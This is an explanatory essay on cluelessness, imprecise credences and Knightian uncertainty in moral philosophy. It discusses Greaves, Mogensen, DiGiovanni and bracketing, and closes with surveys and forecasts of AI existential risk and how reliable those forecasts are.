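# Imprecise credences, cluelessness and Knightian uncertainty in AI risk prioritization

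## What does it mean to be clueless about the consequences of an action?

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the inability to tell which of two actions would have better consequences when all consequences are counted, including those centuries away. The problem is most obvious for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an action only by its results, but almost every moral theory gives results some weight. It is most serious for impartial altruism, which means choosing by total consequences for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. It is also serious for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do. Many people who work on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) defend their work on longtermist grounds, and that defence is hard to sustain if nobody can estimate effects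 on the far future.

Hilary Greaves set out an influential version of the problem in 2016, and Andreas Mogensen and Anthony DiGiovanni have since developed it further. All three use a representation of belief that departs from ordinary probability.

### Risk, uncertainty and sets of probabilities

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A rescue attempt that has a 0.1 chance of saving fifty people and otherwise saves nobody has an expected value of five lives. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person has an exact credence in every proposition she can consider, and when only consequences matter, she picks the action with the highest expected value.

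The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where one knows the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from records, as with fires in buildings. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. The term "Knightian uncertainty" accordingly refers to ignorance so deep that the evidence does not warrant a precise probability. Knight thought the distinction made no difference to how people act in a single decision, viewed in isolation, because they turn their opinions into odds anyway. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that someone betting on a draw from an urn of red and black balls in unknown numbers must act as if the chances were equal.

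Whether that person should also believe the chances are equal is a separate question. The alternative is an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probability functions, called the person's representor, with no further weighting of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. Whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the person. Mahtani's handbook chapter, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates this with snow in London. Suppose someone's credence in snow on New Year's Day runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and in snow on Midsummer's Day from 0.01 to 0.05. Every function gives New Year snow the higher probability, so the person considers it more likely. But only some of the functions give New Year snow a probability above one in four, so there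 is no answer to whether the person considers it more likely than that.

A set of credences differs from a probability distribution over probabilities, though people easily confuse the two. If someone thinks the chance of an event lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and spreads her confidence evenly over that range, she should make decisions using the average, 0.3. A ticket that pays £100 if the event happens is then worth £30 to her, and she should buy it at £25. A wider spread with the same average would lead to the same decision. If she instead has only the set of credences from 0.1 to 0.5, the ticket's expected value ranges from £10 to £50, and she has no basis for choosing the middle. Buying at £25 is then favourable on some credences in the set but not on others.

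Two coins illustrate the case for using sets of credences. One is known to be fair, and nothing is known about the bias of the other. A precise credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for both, even though only the first is based on evidence about the coin. A representor can reflect this difference because it contains only 0.5 for the fair coin and can range from 0 to 1 for the other. Defenders of precise credences reply that their theory also reflects the difference, in how far each credence would move after a few more tosses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply still doesn't explain why it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the fair coin.

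### The case for suspending judgement, and the orthodox reply

Questions about AI are much less clear than questions about coins. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues for imprecise credences using the question of whether working towards a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pause might let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it might come while AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the extra time to help. Computing power and better algorithms might also accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden leap afterwards, or only the careful developers might comply. Someone who has thought hard about all this may be unable to judge a fall in risk more likely than a rise, less likely, or equally likely.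 If pressed for a guess, she would say that a pause helps. But her evidence doesn't favour her way of weighing the considerations over several others, so adopting one number as her credence would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration and leaves open whether credences about a pause should be this imprecise.

Another argument for distinguishing cluelessness from a credence of exactly 0.5 concerns small pieces of evidence. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Suppose our undecided person gives their opinion some weight, and then learns that the count has reached 40,000. If her credence that a pause lowers the risk had been exactly 0.5, she would now think that a pause helps. That seems wrong to DiGiovanni, because a person with no clue still has no clue after getting a little evidence. With a representor, she stays undecided. Suppose her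 credences that a pause lowers the risk run from 0.35 to 0.65 and the new signatures raise each of them by 0.02. The new range, 0.37 to 0.67, still has values on both sides of 0.5. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It distinguishes options that are incomparable (neither is better and they are not exactly equal) from options that tie, since any small improvement to one option breaks a tie. For the same reason, research on the tractable parts of a question may shift every credence a little and leave the direction of the answer as open as before.

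According to DiGiovanni, averaging the set does not remove the arbitrariness, because the choice of weights is arbitrary too. Equal weights have the same problem, because what counts as equal depends on how one describes the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. If we spread probability evenly over side lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side under one half is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the areas of the faces, the probability is 1/4.

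Orthodox Bayesians hold that each rational person settles on one credence function, by whatever means, and that the better action is the one with the higher expected value under it. Two people with the same evidence may then disagree, but neither is clueless or has rational grounds for unease. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) sets out this answer before exploring the alternative, and allows that the Bayesian view may be correct.

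Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, defends the orthodox view with an argument about sequential bets. Suppose one bet wins £15 if a proposition is false and loses £10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they bring in £5 whatever happens. A person whose credence in the proposition runs from 0.1 to 0.8 has no determinate reason to take either bet on its own, so she may turn down both in turn and forgo a certain £5. DiGiovanni replies that people with imprecise credences can avoid such losses without going against their preferences, provided they take their earlier choices into account.

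Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to imprecise credences. If murky evidence cannot pick out one number, it cannot pick out one interval either, such as 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr concludes that such evidence calls at most for uncertainty about which exact credence to have. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are somewhat arbitrary and attributes this to vagueness in our beliefs, but maintains that a range is still less arbitrary than a point.

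Carr's objection defeats the claim that arbitrariness alone disqualifies exact credences, since arbitrariness would then disqualify ranges too. But the objection doesn't answer the argument from mild sweetening. Someone who is unsure which exact credence to have, and who acts on an average of the candidates that comes to 0.5, will still change her mind over six thousand signatures. An orthodox Bayesian can accept this and add that a credence of 0.51 is still a reason, though a weak one. Much of the dispute is about whether that is acceptable.

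### Simple cases

Greaves's argument starts from the small good deed of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The foreseeable effects favour helping, but helping has the better consequences overall only if the unforeseeable effects don't outweigh them. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought they would not, because remote effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves argues that remote effects do not die away. Helping makes both pedestrians a few seconds later everywhere they go, and it also delays the people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds very probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then lives a different life and has different descendants, so the number of people whose existence depends on the deed grows from one generation to the next.

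These effects also don't cancel out. Suppose each of them adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal chance, independently of the rest. The running total is then a random walk. Its average is zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. That distance is about 8 units after a hundred steps and about 80 after ten thousand. If help across the road is worth one unit, the total of the other effects will almost certainly be much larger, whether good or bad. Greaves accepts that nobody can therefore justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will turn out better.

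People can still choose by expected value, however, because the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead, through some chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to do so. If the dictator has the same probability q either way and does harm H, he contributes qH − qH = 0 to the difference in expected value between the two acts. Every other effect of this kind cancels in the same way, leaving only the foreseeable benefit, which favours helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is not a problem for anyone.

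The philosopher James Lenman, who used cluelessness to argue against consequentialism in 2000, rejects the step that makes the two probabilities equal. It relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal credence when the evidence favours none of them, and in its general form that principle contradicts itself. The cubes illustrate this, as does an example from Greaves in which someone is about to take a book from a shelf and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. Under the principle, your credence that the book is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/n if you divide them into n colours.

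Greaves replies that the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted principle of indifference. Bayesian analysis of medical trials normally starts from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, so a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the proper restriction for most cases of interest. She relies instead on the intuition that the paired stories about the dictator are exactly symmetrical and deserve equal credence. This intuition is not a proof, but without some form of indifference, Lenman could not criticise a person who for no reason put a credence of 0.9 on the story in which helping old ladies produces dictators.

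### Complex cases

Many choices lack this mirror-image structure. Greaves speaks of complex cluelessness between two actions, A1 and A2, under three conditions:

- CC1: some reasons suggest that A1 has a systematic tendency towards much better unforeseeable effects than A2.
- CC2: other reasons suggest the same of A2 over A1.
- CC3: it is unclear how to weigh the one set of reasons against the other.

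Greaves's main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and time. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and when she wrote, independent charity evaluators consistently ranked it top. Their standard calculation counted the malaria deaths that nets prevent among children under five, but left out how those children's survival affects everyone else. A child who lives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children in turn, while lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents choose to have. If the net effect is a larger population, there are serious arguments for thinking that good, neutral or bad, and its importance may well exceed the benefit to the child. Greaves thinks we can neither dismiss the hypothesis that the harm outweighs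 the good nor be confident of it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the direct health benefit is worth 1 and the effect of a larger population is worth +10 if growth is good and −10 if it is bad. With credence p that growth is good, the expected value of the nets is 1 + 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 9, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.45. Someone whose values of p run from 0.3 to 0.7 gets expected values from −3 to +5. A principle of indifference does not justify setting p at 0.5. The case for overpopulation and the case for underpopulation rest on different facts and are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

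Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, whose effects are complex by Greaves's own account. The supposedly simple case is therefore complex, and so are most acts that affect other people. The objection succeeds against the example, but it does less damage to the distinction if we classify single effects instead of whole acts. The effects of a few seconds' delay still cancel in expectation, even if the effects of the grandmother's stories do not. But one complex effect, if large enough, can leave it unclear whether the act is better overall, so very few acts remain simple even with this change.

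### What may a clueless person do?

Greaves explores the idea that rationality requires imprecise credences in the complex cases. These credences are represented by a set of credence functions, called a representor, which includes every function the evidence supports equally well. On this view, an agent is clueless when the functions in the representor differ on which act has the highest expected value. Greaves considers three criteria for which acts are permissible in that situation.

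On the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some other available act has higher expected value under every credence function. (DiGiovanni and others call this rule maximality; Mogensen uses "liberal" for a different rule.) The bednet donor may then either give or refrain. Greaves thinks this makes the donor's predicament too easy, because it puts her in the position of Buridan's ass, the animal of legend that starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. Sensible people who know they face a tie just pick an option without distress, whereas many would-be donors are distressed, and some give less than they otherwise would, or nothing.

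The restrictive criterion permits an act only if no alternative has higher expected value under any probability function. By this criterion, neither giving nor refraining is permissible. That is an odd moral dilemma, because neither option need involve anything abhorrent. And if both options are equally forbidden, one may as well pick at random again.

Greaves finds the supervaluational criterion the most promising. It makes an act determinately permissible if no alternative does better under any credence function (her printed definition has "all", but her discussion requires "any"). An act is determinately impermissible if under each function some alternative does better. Otherwise its status is indeterminate. In the bednet example, almost every function makes one option required and the other wrong, but which option is required varies between functions. The donor wants to act permissibly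 and has to choose, but it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. This explains the donor's discomfort better than a tie or a dilemma would, though it doesn't settle whether she should fund the nets.

Greaves ends by doubting how deep the phenomenon goes. A government considering war or higher taxes meets all three conditions, CC1 to CC3, and so does a person choosing a degree course, thinking about having children or wondering whether to give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily and without much worry, and Greaves regards constant paralysis over them as close to an illness. So either the altruist's paralysis is also a pathology, or CC1 to CC3 fail to capture what troubles her. Yim's objection strengthens this doubt by adding helping old ladies across roads to the list of decisions that meet the conditions.

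The doubt is about a feeling, though, and people's calm about caffeine is no reason to weigh the arguments about population one way or the other. A student can pick a degree without believing it is the best one for her. But someone who gives to a charity because it does the most good per pound is relying on a ranking of charities by their total consequences, and she has no such ranking if her credences are as imprecise as those in the bednet example.

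## Do imprecise credences leave charitable causes unranked?

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) centres on a comparison of two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation, the bednet charity in Greaves's example, spends about $4.50 on each net, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a child under five for just under $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good will fund the nets, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen argues that someone whose only aim is to do the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer either charity.

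### Mogensen's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the acts open to us.
2. Our evidence about those effects is too thin for exact probabilities, so a rational donor has imprecise credences.
3. Her representor is wide enough that at least one function in it gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. She follows maximality, so she prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in her representor.

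It follows that she does not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. She does not prefer Make-A-Wish either, because other functions favour the nets.

Mogensen supports the first premise with an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. For the second premise, he adds to Greaves's doubts about population. Studies conflict on whether parents' decisions to have fewer children fully offset the deaths that nets prevent. Larger populations strain the environment, but over long stretches of history they have also coincided with faster innovation. Healthier children may speed up economic growth. These effects presumably change the risk of extinction a little, and nobody knows in which direction.

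Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, assign invented numbers to the case. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor funds the wish, but if she funds nets it is p, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value of funding the wish is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The expected value of funding nets is 60 − 150p, which ranges from 15 down to −60 and is below 6 when p exceeds 0.36.

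Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the third premise, because nobody has a good theory of how wide a representor should be. One proposal is that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Against this, the philosopher James Joyce describes a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every biased coin is matched by one with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be anything, yet the right credence in heads is exactly 1/2. Mogensen therefore relies largely on intuition, which he considers strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

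The intuition has to establish less than this admission suggests. On Bostrom's figure, one life is worth no more than a change of one in ten thousand trillion in the risk of extinction. To reject the third premise, a donor must be confident that no reasonable probability function has her gift raising the risk by even that much, relative to granting a wish. The first premise is what makes the required increase so small, and people who doubt such calculations about the far future have more reason to resist that premise than the third.

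Longtermists might reply that donors should skip both charities and work on the far future directly, for instance by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI. Mogensen answers that we have no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and won't get any, because the effects unfold over periods too long to observe. People fall back on intuitive conjectures, and such conjectures have a poor record in fields where evidence can test them. He calls for further study but expects that maximality will not require anyone to fund these projects. (DiGiovanni later applied a similar rule to AI safety work.)

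Mogensen is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and that he knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings, takes the long term seriously and does not understate our uncertainty. He compares his argument to other sceptical arguments that philosophers cannot answer but still do not accept. So he challenges the justification for the rankings but leaves open whether they are true.

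### Three decision rules

Let R be the representor, S the set of available acts and EV_P(A) the expected value of act A under the probability function P. Under maximality, a person prefers A to B if and only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every P in R. She may choose any act in S unless she prefers another act in S to it. The rule's main attraction is that it never makes her prefer one act to another when her credences don't settle which is better.

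Mogensen compares maximality with two alternatives. The liberal rule permits A only if some P in R gives EV_P(A) ≥ EV_P(B) for every B in S. (Greaves uses "liberal criterion" for maximality, which is a different rule.) The worst-case rule, known as Γ-maxmin, scores each act by its lowest expected value under any function in R and requires the act with the highest score.

With three acts and two probability functions, the rules come apart:

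| Act | Value under P1 | Value under P2 | Maximality | Liberal rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | permits | forbids | requires |
| B | 3 | 0 | permits | permits | forbids |
| C | 0 | 3 | permits | permits | forbids |

Maximality permits A because B does worse than A under P2 and C does worse than A under P1. A is not the best act under either function, so the liberal rule forbids it. It seems odd to permit an act that every function in the representor ranks below some other act. The oddity disappears if the person can toss a fair coin to choose between B and C. The toss has an expected value of 1.5 under both functions, so maximality then forbids A too.

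With only two acts, maximality and the liberal rule agree, and both yield Mogensen's result about the two charities. With more options, the rules may disagree. Suppose Make-A-Wish ranks above nets under one function because nets are expected to cause harmful population growth. Family planning would presumably rank above both charities under that function. If some other option beats Make-A-Wish under every function that ranks it above nets, the liberal rule forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. Maximality still permits it unless a single alternative beats it under every function. Mogensen doubts that donors can find alternatives whose side effects are well enough understood.

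### Bets that test maximality

Daniel Ellsberg's urn (1961) gives maximality some support. The urn contains 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. You can bet on either red or black to win $100. On a second draw, you can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" for the same prize. Many people choose red and then "black or yellow", so that they know their chances of winning both times (1/3 and 2/3). No single probability function favours both bets, because red is better than black only if black has a probability below 1/3, and "black or yellow" is better than "red or yellow" only if black has a probability above 1/3. Maximality permits this combination, but the liberal rule does not, and Mogensen counts that against the liberal rule.

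The support is fairly weak. The two rules agree on any choice between two acts, so the liberal rule can forbid the popular combination only if people choose both bets as a package. Even then, all the packages tie when black has a probability of exactly 1/3, so the rule forbids the popular one only if the rival packages carry a small bonus. Maximality also permits the opposite bets, so it doesn't explain why people prefer known chances. The worst-case rule does, because the lowest expected value of a bet on red is about $33, compared with nothing for black, and the lowest for "black or yellow" is about $67, compared with $33 for "red or yellow".

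Elga's pair of bets counts against maximality. Bet A wins £15 if a proposition H is false and loses £10 if H is true. Bet B reverses these outcomes, so taking both bets guarantees £5. For someone with credence p in H, the expected value of A in pounds is 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and that of B is 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. If her credences span values below 0.4 and above 0.6, maximality lets her decline both bets and forgo the certain £5, even if she knew beforehand that she would be offered both.

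Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule against this argument. Suppose the person's credences in H run from 0.1 to 0.8. If she has taken A, she will also take B, because A alone could be worth as little as −£5 and the pair is worth a certain £5. If she has declined A, she will decline B, which could be worth as little as −£7.50. If she thinks ahead, she takes A and collects the £5. But the rule has serious drawbacks. It requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate of each act were correct, and it can require them to pay to avoid free information. With the invented numbers for the two charities, it would require the donor to fund the wish, because nets score −60 on the most pessimistic estimate.

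A defender of maximality can instead apply the rule to whole plans. Under every function, declining both bets is worth nothing and taking both is worth £5, so maximality forbids the plan of declining both. The defender must then give up the principle that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

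Money-pump arguments raise the same issue without any bets. In a version that Johan Gustafsson discussed in 2022, a person trades one option for another she finds incomparable, then trades that for a slightly worse version of the first. Suppose a donor moves £100 from nets to Make-A-Wish, then moves it back for a fee of £1. Maximality permits each step on its own, because £100 of wishes is incomparable with both £100 and £99 of nets. She can therefore end up with £99 of nets when she could have kept £100.

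Kollin and colleagues reply with "wise choice", Wlodek Rabinowicz's procedure. A person considers only plans that she would never have reason to abandon partway, and among those she rules out any whose result is worse than another's. This rules out paying the fee, because leaving the money where it was is better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a related rule protects people from dominated sequences of choices, even under uncertainty. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

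These replies reject the principle that a person should consider only the options still ahead of her. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026) treats that principle as much less plausible than the claim it is meant to overturn, that impartial altruists need an argument about expected consequences before they prefer an act. Without the principle, two donors with the same beliefs and options can be permitted different choices. Suppose both have £100 at Make-A-Wish and can move it to nets for £1. The donor whose money started at Make-A-Wish is permitted to move it, but the donor who moved hers from nets is not permitted to move it back. This difference is mildly odd, but people who keep to plans already face it.

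### Deferring to someone who knows more

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a puzzle about a person who has no preference between two things even when someone slightly improves one of them. Suppose a donor feels this way about a donation to nets and a donation to Make-A-Wish. A fair coin has decided which donation goes in which of two sealed envelopes, and someone then adds £1 to the left one. The left envelope seems better, because each envelope is equally likely to contain either donation and the left one has an extra pound. But the donor would have no preference if she knew how the coin had landed, whether heads or tails. If she defers to what she would think with more information, she should have no preference now. *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on the puzzle to show that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy several plausible constraints at once.

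Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, extend the puzzle to choices that affect two people. Suppose the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable. In one lottery, heads makes the first person an artist and the second a banker, and tails swaps them. In the other, heads gives both people a slightly improved artist's life, and tails makes both bankers. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, which suggests that it is better overall. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with every outcome of the first, which suggests that it isn't. Tarsney and colleagues treat this as an argument against incomparability, but concede that its defenders have a natural reply: they can deny that a better lottery must have some outcome better than an outcome of its rival.

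Maximality offers the same way out in the envelope case. Suppose that, under some function, the donation to nets is worth n and the donation to Make-A-Wish is worth m. The right envelope is then worth (n + m)/2, and the left is worth that plus the value of the extra pound. The left envelope is therefore better under every function, so maximality requires choosing it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defends the principle behind this verdict, which favours a prospect that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The drawback is that the donor knows in advance that she will lose her preference when she learns how the coin landed.

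DiGiovanni replies that both arguments concern the form of a ranking. They don't show that nets have better expected consequences than wishes, or the reverse, so they give an altruist no reason to choose either. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an essay selected for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, accepts this reply but points to a different kind of deference. Suppose a researcher who shares our values has studied evidence that we cannot inspect and reports that one intervention has better expected consequences than another. Her report is evidence about the consequences even though we cannot reproduce her reasoning, just as a doctor's advice is evidence about treatments.

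The same essay argues that gathering information before choosing is at least as good as committing to an intervention now, since a better-informed successor can still pick it. This holds only if waiting closes off no options and has no large effects of its own. Complex cluelessness makes the second condition hard to meet, because the research and the delay also have long-run effects that nobody can weigh. The point about experts is sound, but it helps only if some expert is less clueless than we are about total consequences.

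### Letting justification come in degrees

Other entrants in the forum's competition objected to maximality itself, because it lets a single credence function block a preference that holds overwhelmingly under all the others. Suppose a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. Trivial evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would then make acting obligatory. The rule also ignores where most of a range lies. Someone whose credence that an AI pause reduces risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65 seems to lean towards a pause, but maximality treats her the same as someone whose range is centred on 0.5.

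A simple remedy is to average the probability functions, weighting each by its plausibility. DiGiovanni objects that the weights are arbitrary too, and Kollin and colleagues say that demanding exact weights while rejecting exact credences borders on incoherence.

A more modest remedy keeps the range of expected values but lets one act be better than another to some degree. Suppose the expected value of an act, compared with doing nothing, runs from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its degree of betterness could then be (u + l)/(u − l), which approaches 1 as the downside shrinks and −1 as the upside shrinks. If nets have a direct benefit d and other effects worth between −h and h, with h larger than d, the degree is d/h. Greater uncertainty about the other effects then gradually weakens the case for nets without eliminating it.

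This result depends on the range being symmetrical around the direct benefit, and a clueless person cannot claim that it is. One version of the index compares two acts by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of their half-widths. With Kollin and colleagues' numbers, the wish is worth exactly 6 and the other act's net value runs from −60 to 15, so the index is −28.5/37.5, or −0.76, strongly in favour of the wish. If we lower the highest probability of depletion from 0.8 to 0.4, the net value runs from 0 to 15 and the index becomes +0.2. The index changes sign when that highest probability is 0.42, so it gives no guidance to a donor who cannot say whether her range should end at 0.4 or 0.8.

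Comparing midpoints can also reverse the ranking of two acts when the same background effects are added to both. Suppose act A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability functions, and act B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so A has the higher midpoint. If background effects worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 are added to both acts, A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1. B now has the higher midpoint, even though the difference between the acts is unchanged under each function. Taking the midpoint of the differences avoids this, but it can produce cycles in which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A.

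The torture case remains a serious problem for maximality as a complete account of what we have reason to do. But the objection works because the benefits are huge and the harm is trivial. Defenders of cluelessness think the choice between nets and wishes is different, because we cannot tell which end of the range is further from zero.

### Setting aside the effects we cannot weigh

Bracketing starts from the common-sense idea that a donor should base her decision on the effects she can assess and ignore the rest. Kollin and colleagues give two versions. In the bottom-up version, we set aside each beneficiary for whom the probability functions disagree about which act is better, and add up the expected values for everyone else. In the charity case, this excludes future generations. The remaining expected values are 10 for the child saved from malaria and 1 for the child who gets a wish, so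 the donor should fund the nets.

The bottom-up version goes wrong when uncertainties about different people cancel. Suppose a coin of unknown bias decides how three people fare:

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

B has a total of 20 whatever happens, and A has 11. But it is unclear which act is better for the second or third person, so we set both people aside and choose A because it gives the first person 1. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which finds the largest groups of people for whom all the functions rank the acts the same way, and follows that ranking if the rankings for different groups don't conflict. Here the largest group is all three people, so B ranks higher. In the charity case the largest group is the two children, and nets still rank higher.

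Both versions can rank acts in a circle, because different comparisons leave out different people. Kollin and colleagues avoid the resulting money pumps by first ruling out plans that are worse in total, then bracketing among those that remain. They aren't confident that this is the best solution and suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information.

A deeper problem is what to count as a beneficiary. Our acts change who will be born, so future people are hard to match across outcomes. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, but the choice of units can change the answer. Conflicts between groups are also a problem. Eating less meat spares farmed animals, but it may also leave more habitat for wild animals with bad lives. If we can assess the effects on each group but not on both together, bracketing gives two opposite verdicts and no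 way to choose between them.

Where bracketing works, it favours causes with near-term benefits, since we usually know more about those. It therefore ranks nets above wishes, but this ranking means something different from Singer's. Kollin and colleagues allow that bracketing may determine which act we should choose without determining which is better. A donor who follows it can say that nets do more good among the effects she can assess, but not that they do more good overall.

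A later variant, metanormative bracketing, sets aside whole normative views instead of beneficiaries. Suppose someone gives most of her weight to impartial altruism with imprecise credences, and a little to the view that she should follow her conscience. The altruistic view gives no verdict on kicking a puppy, because the long-run effects could be good or bad overall. If she averages the two views, the average gives no verdict either, because the altruistic view dominates it. If she sets the altruistic view aside, her conscience forbids the kick. Bracketing therefore rules out obvious wrongs without exact credences, though its verdicts can depend on whether she counts, say, honesty and loyalty as one view or two. It can also lead back to longtermism, because if she gives even slight weight to a view with exact credences, the astronomical stakes on that view may outweigh everything else, unless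 she denies that its numbers belong on the same scale as those of her other views.

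## Are estimates of AI existential risk Knightian, and what should forecasters report?

Estimates of the risk that AI will destroy humanity vary widely with who answers and how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, most of them leaders or researchers in the field, gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The question did not single out AI. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals gave a median of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

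Lower figures come from a tournament held between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Their medians for AI alone are in the last two rows below.

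| Group | Date | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | about 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

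The tournament's participants had months to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. Whether the risk is Knightian depends on whether the evidence warrants any of their estimates. Disagreement alone doesn't settle this, since one group may be right.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, so a forecaster whose number supports the restriction must be able to explain where the number came from.

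Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

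An estimate can also come from a tested theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

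That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if she has been right often enough before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could justify this trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on about one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence which is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. (Both scores compare a forecast with what happened.)

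These totals assume that the forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in the questions hides the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts are enough under either score. About a thousand are enough if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore expose a habit of exaggerating small risks. But it couldn't show that skill with those events carries over to extinction by AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

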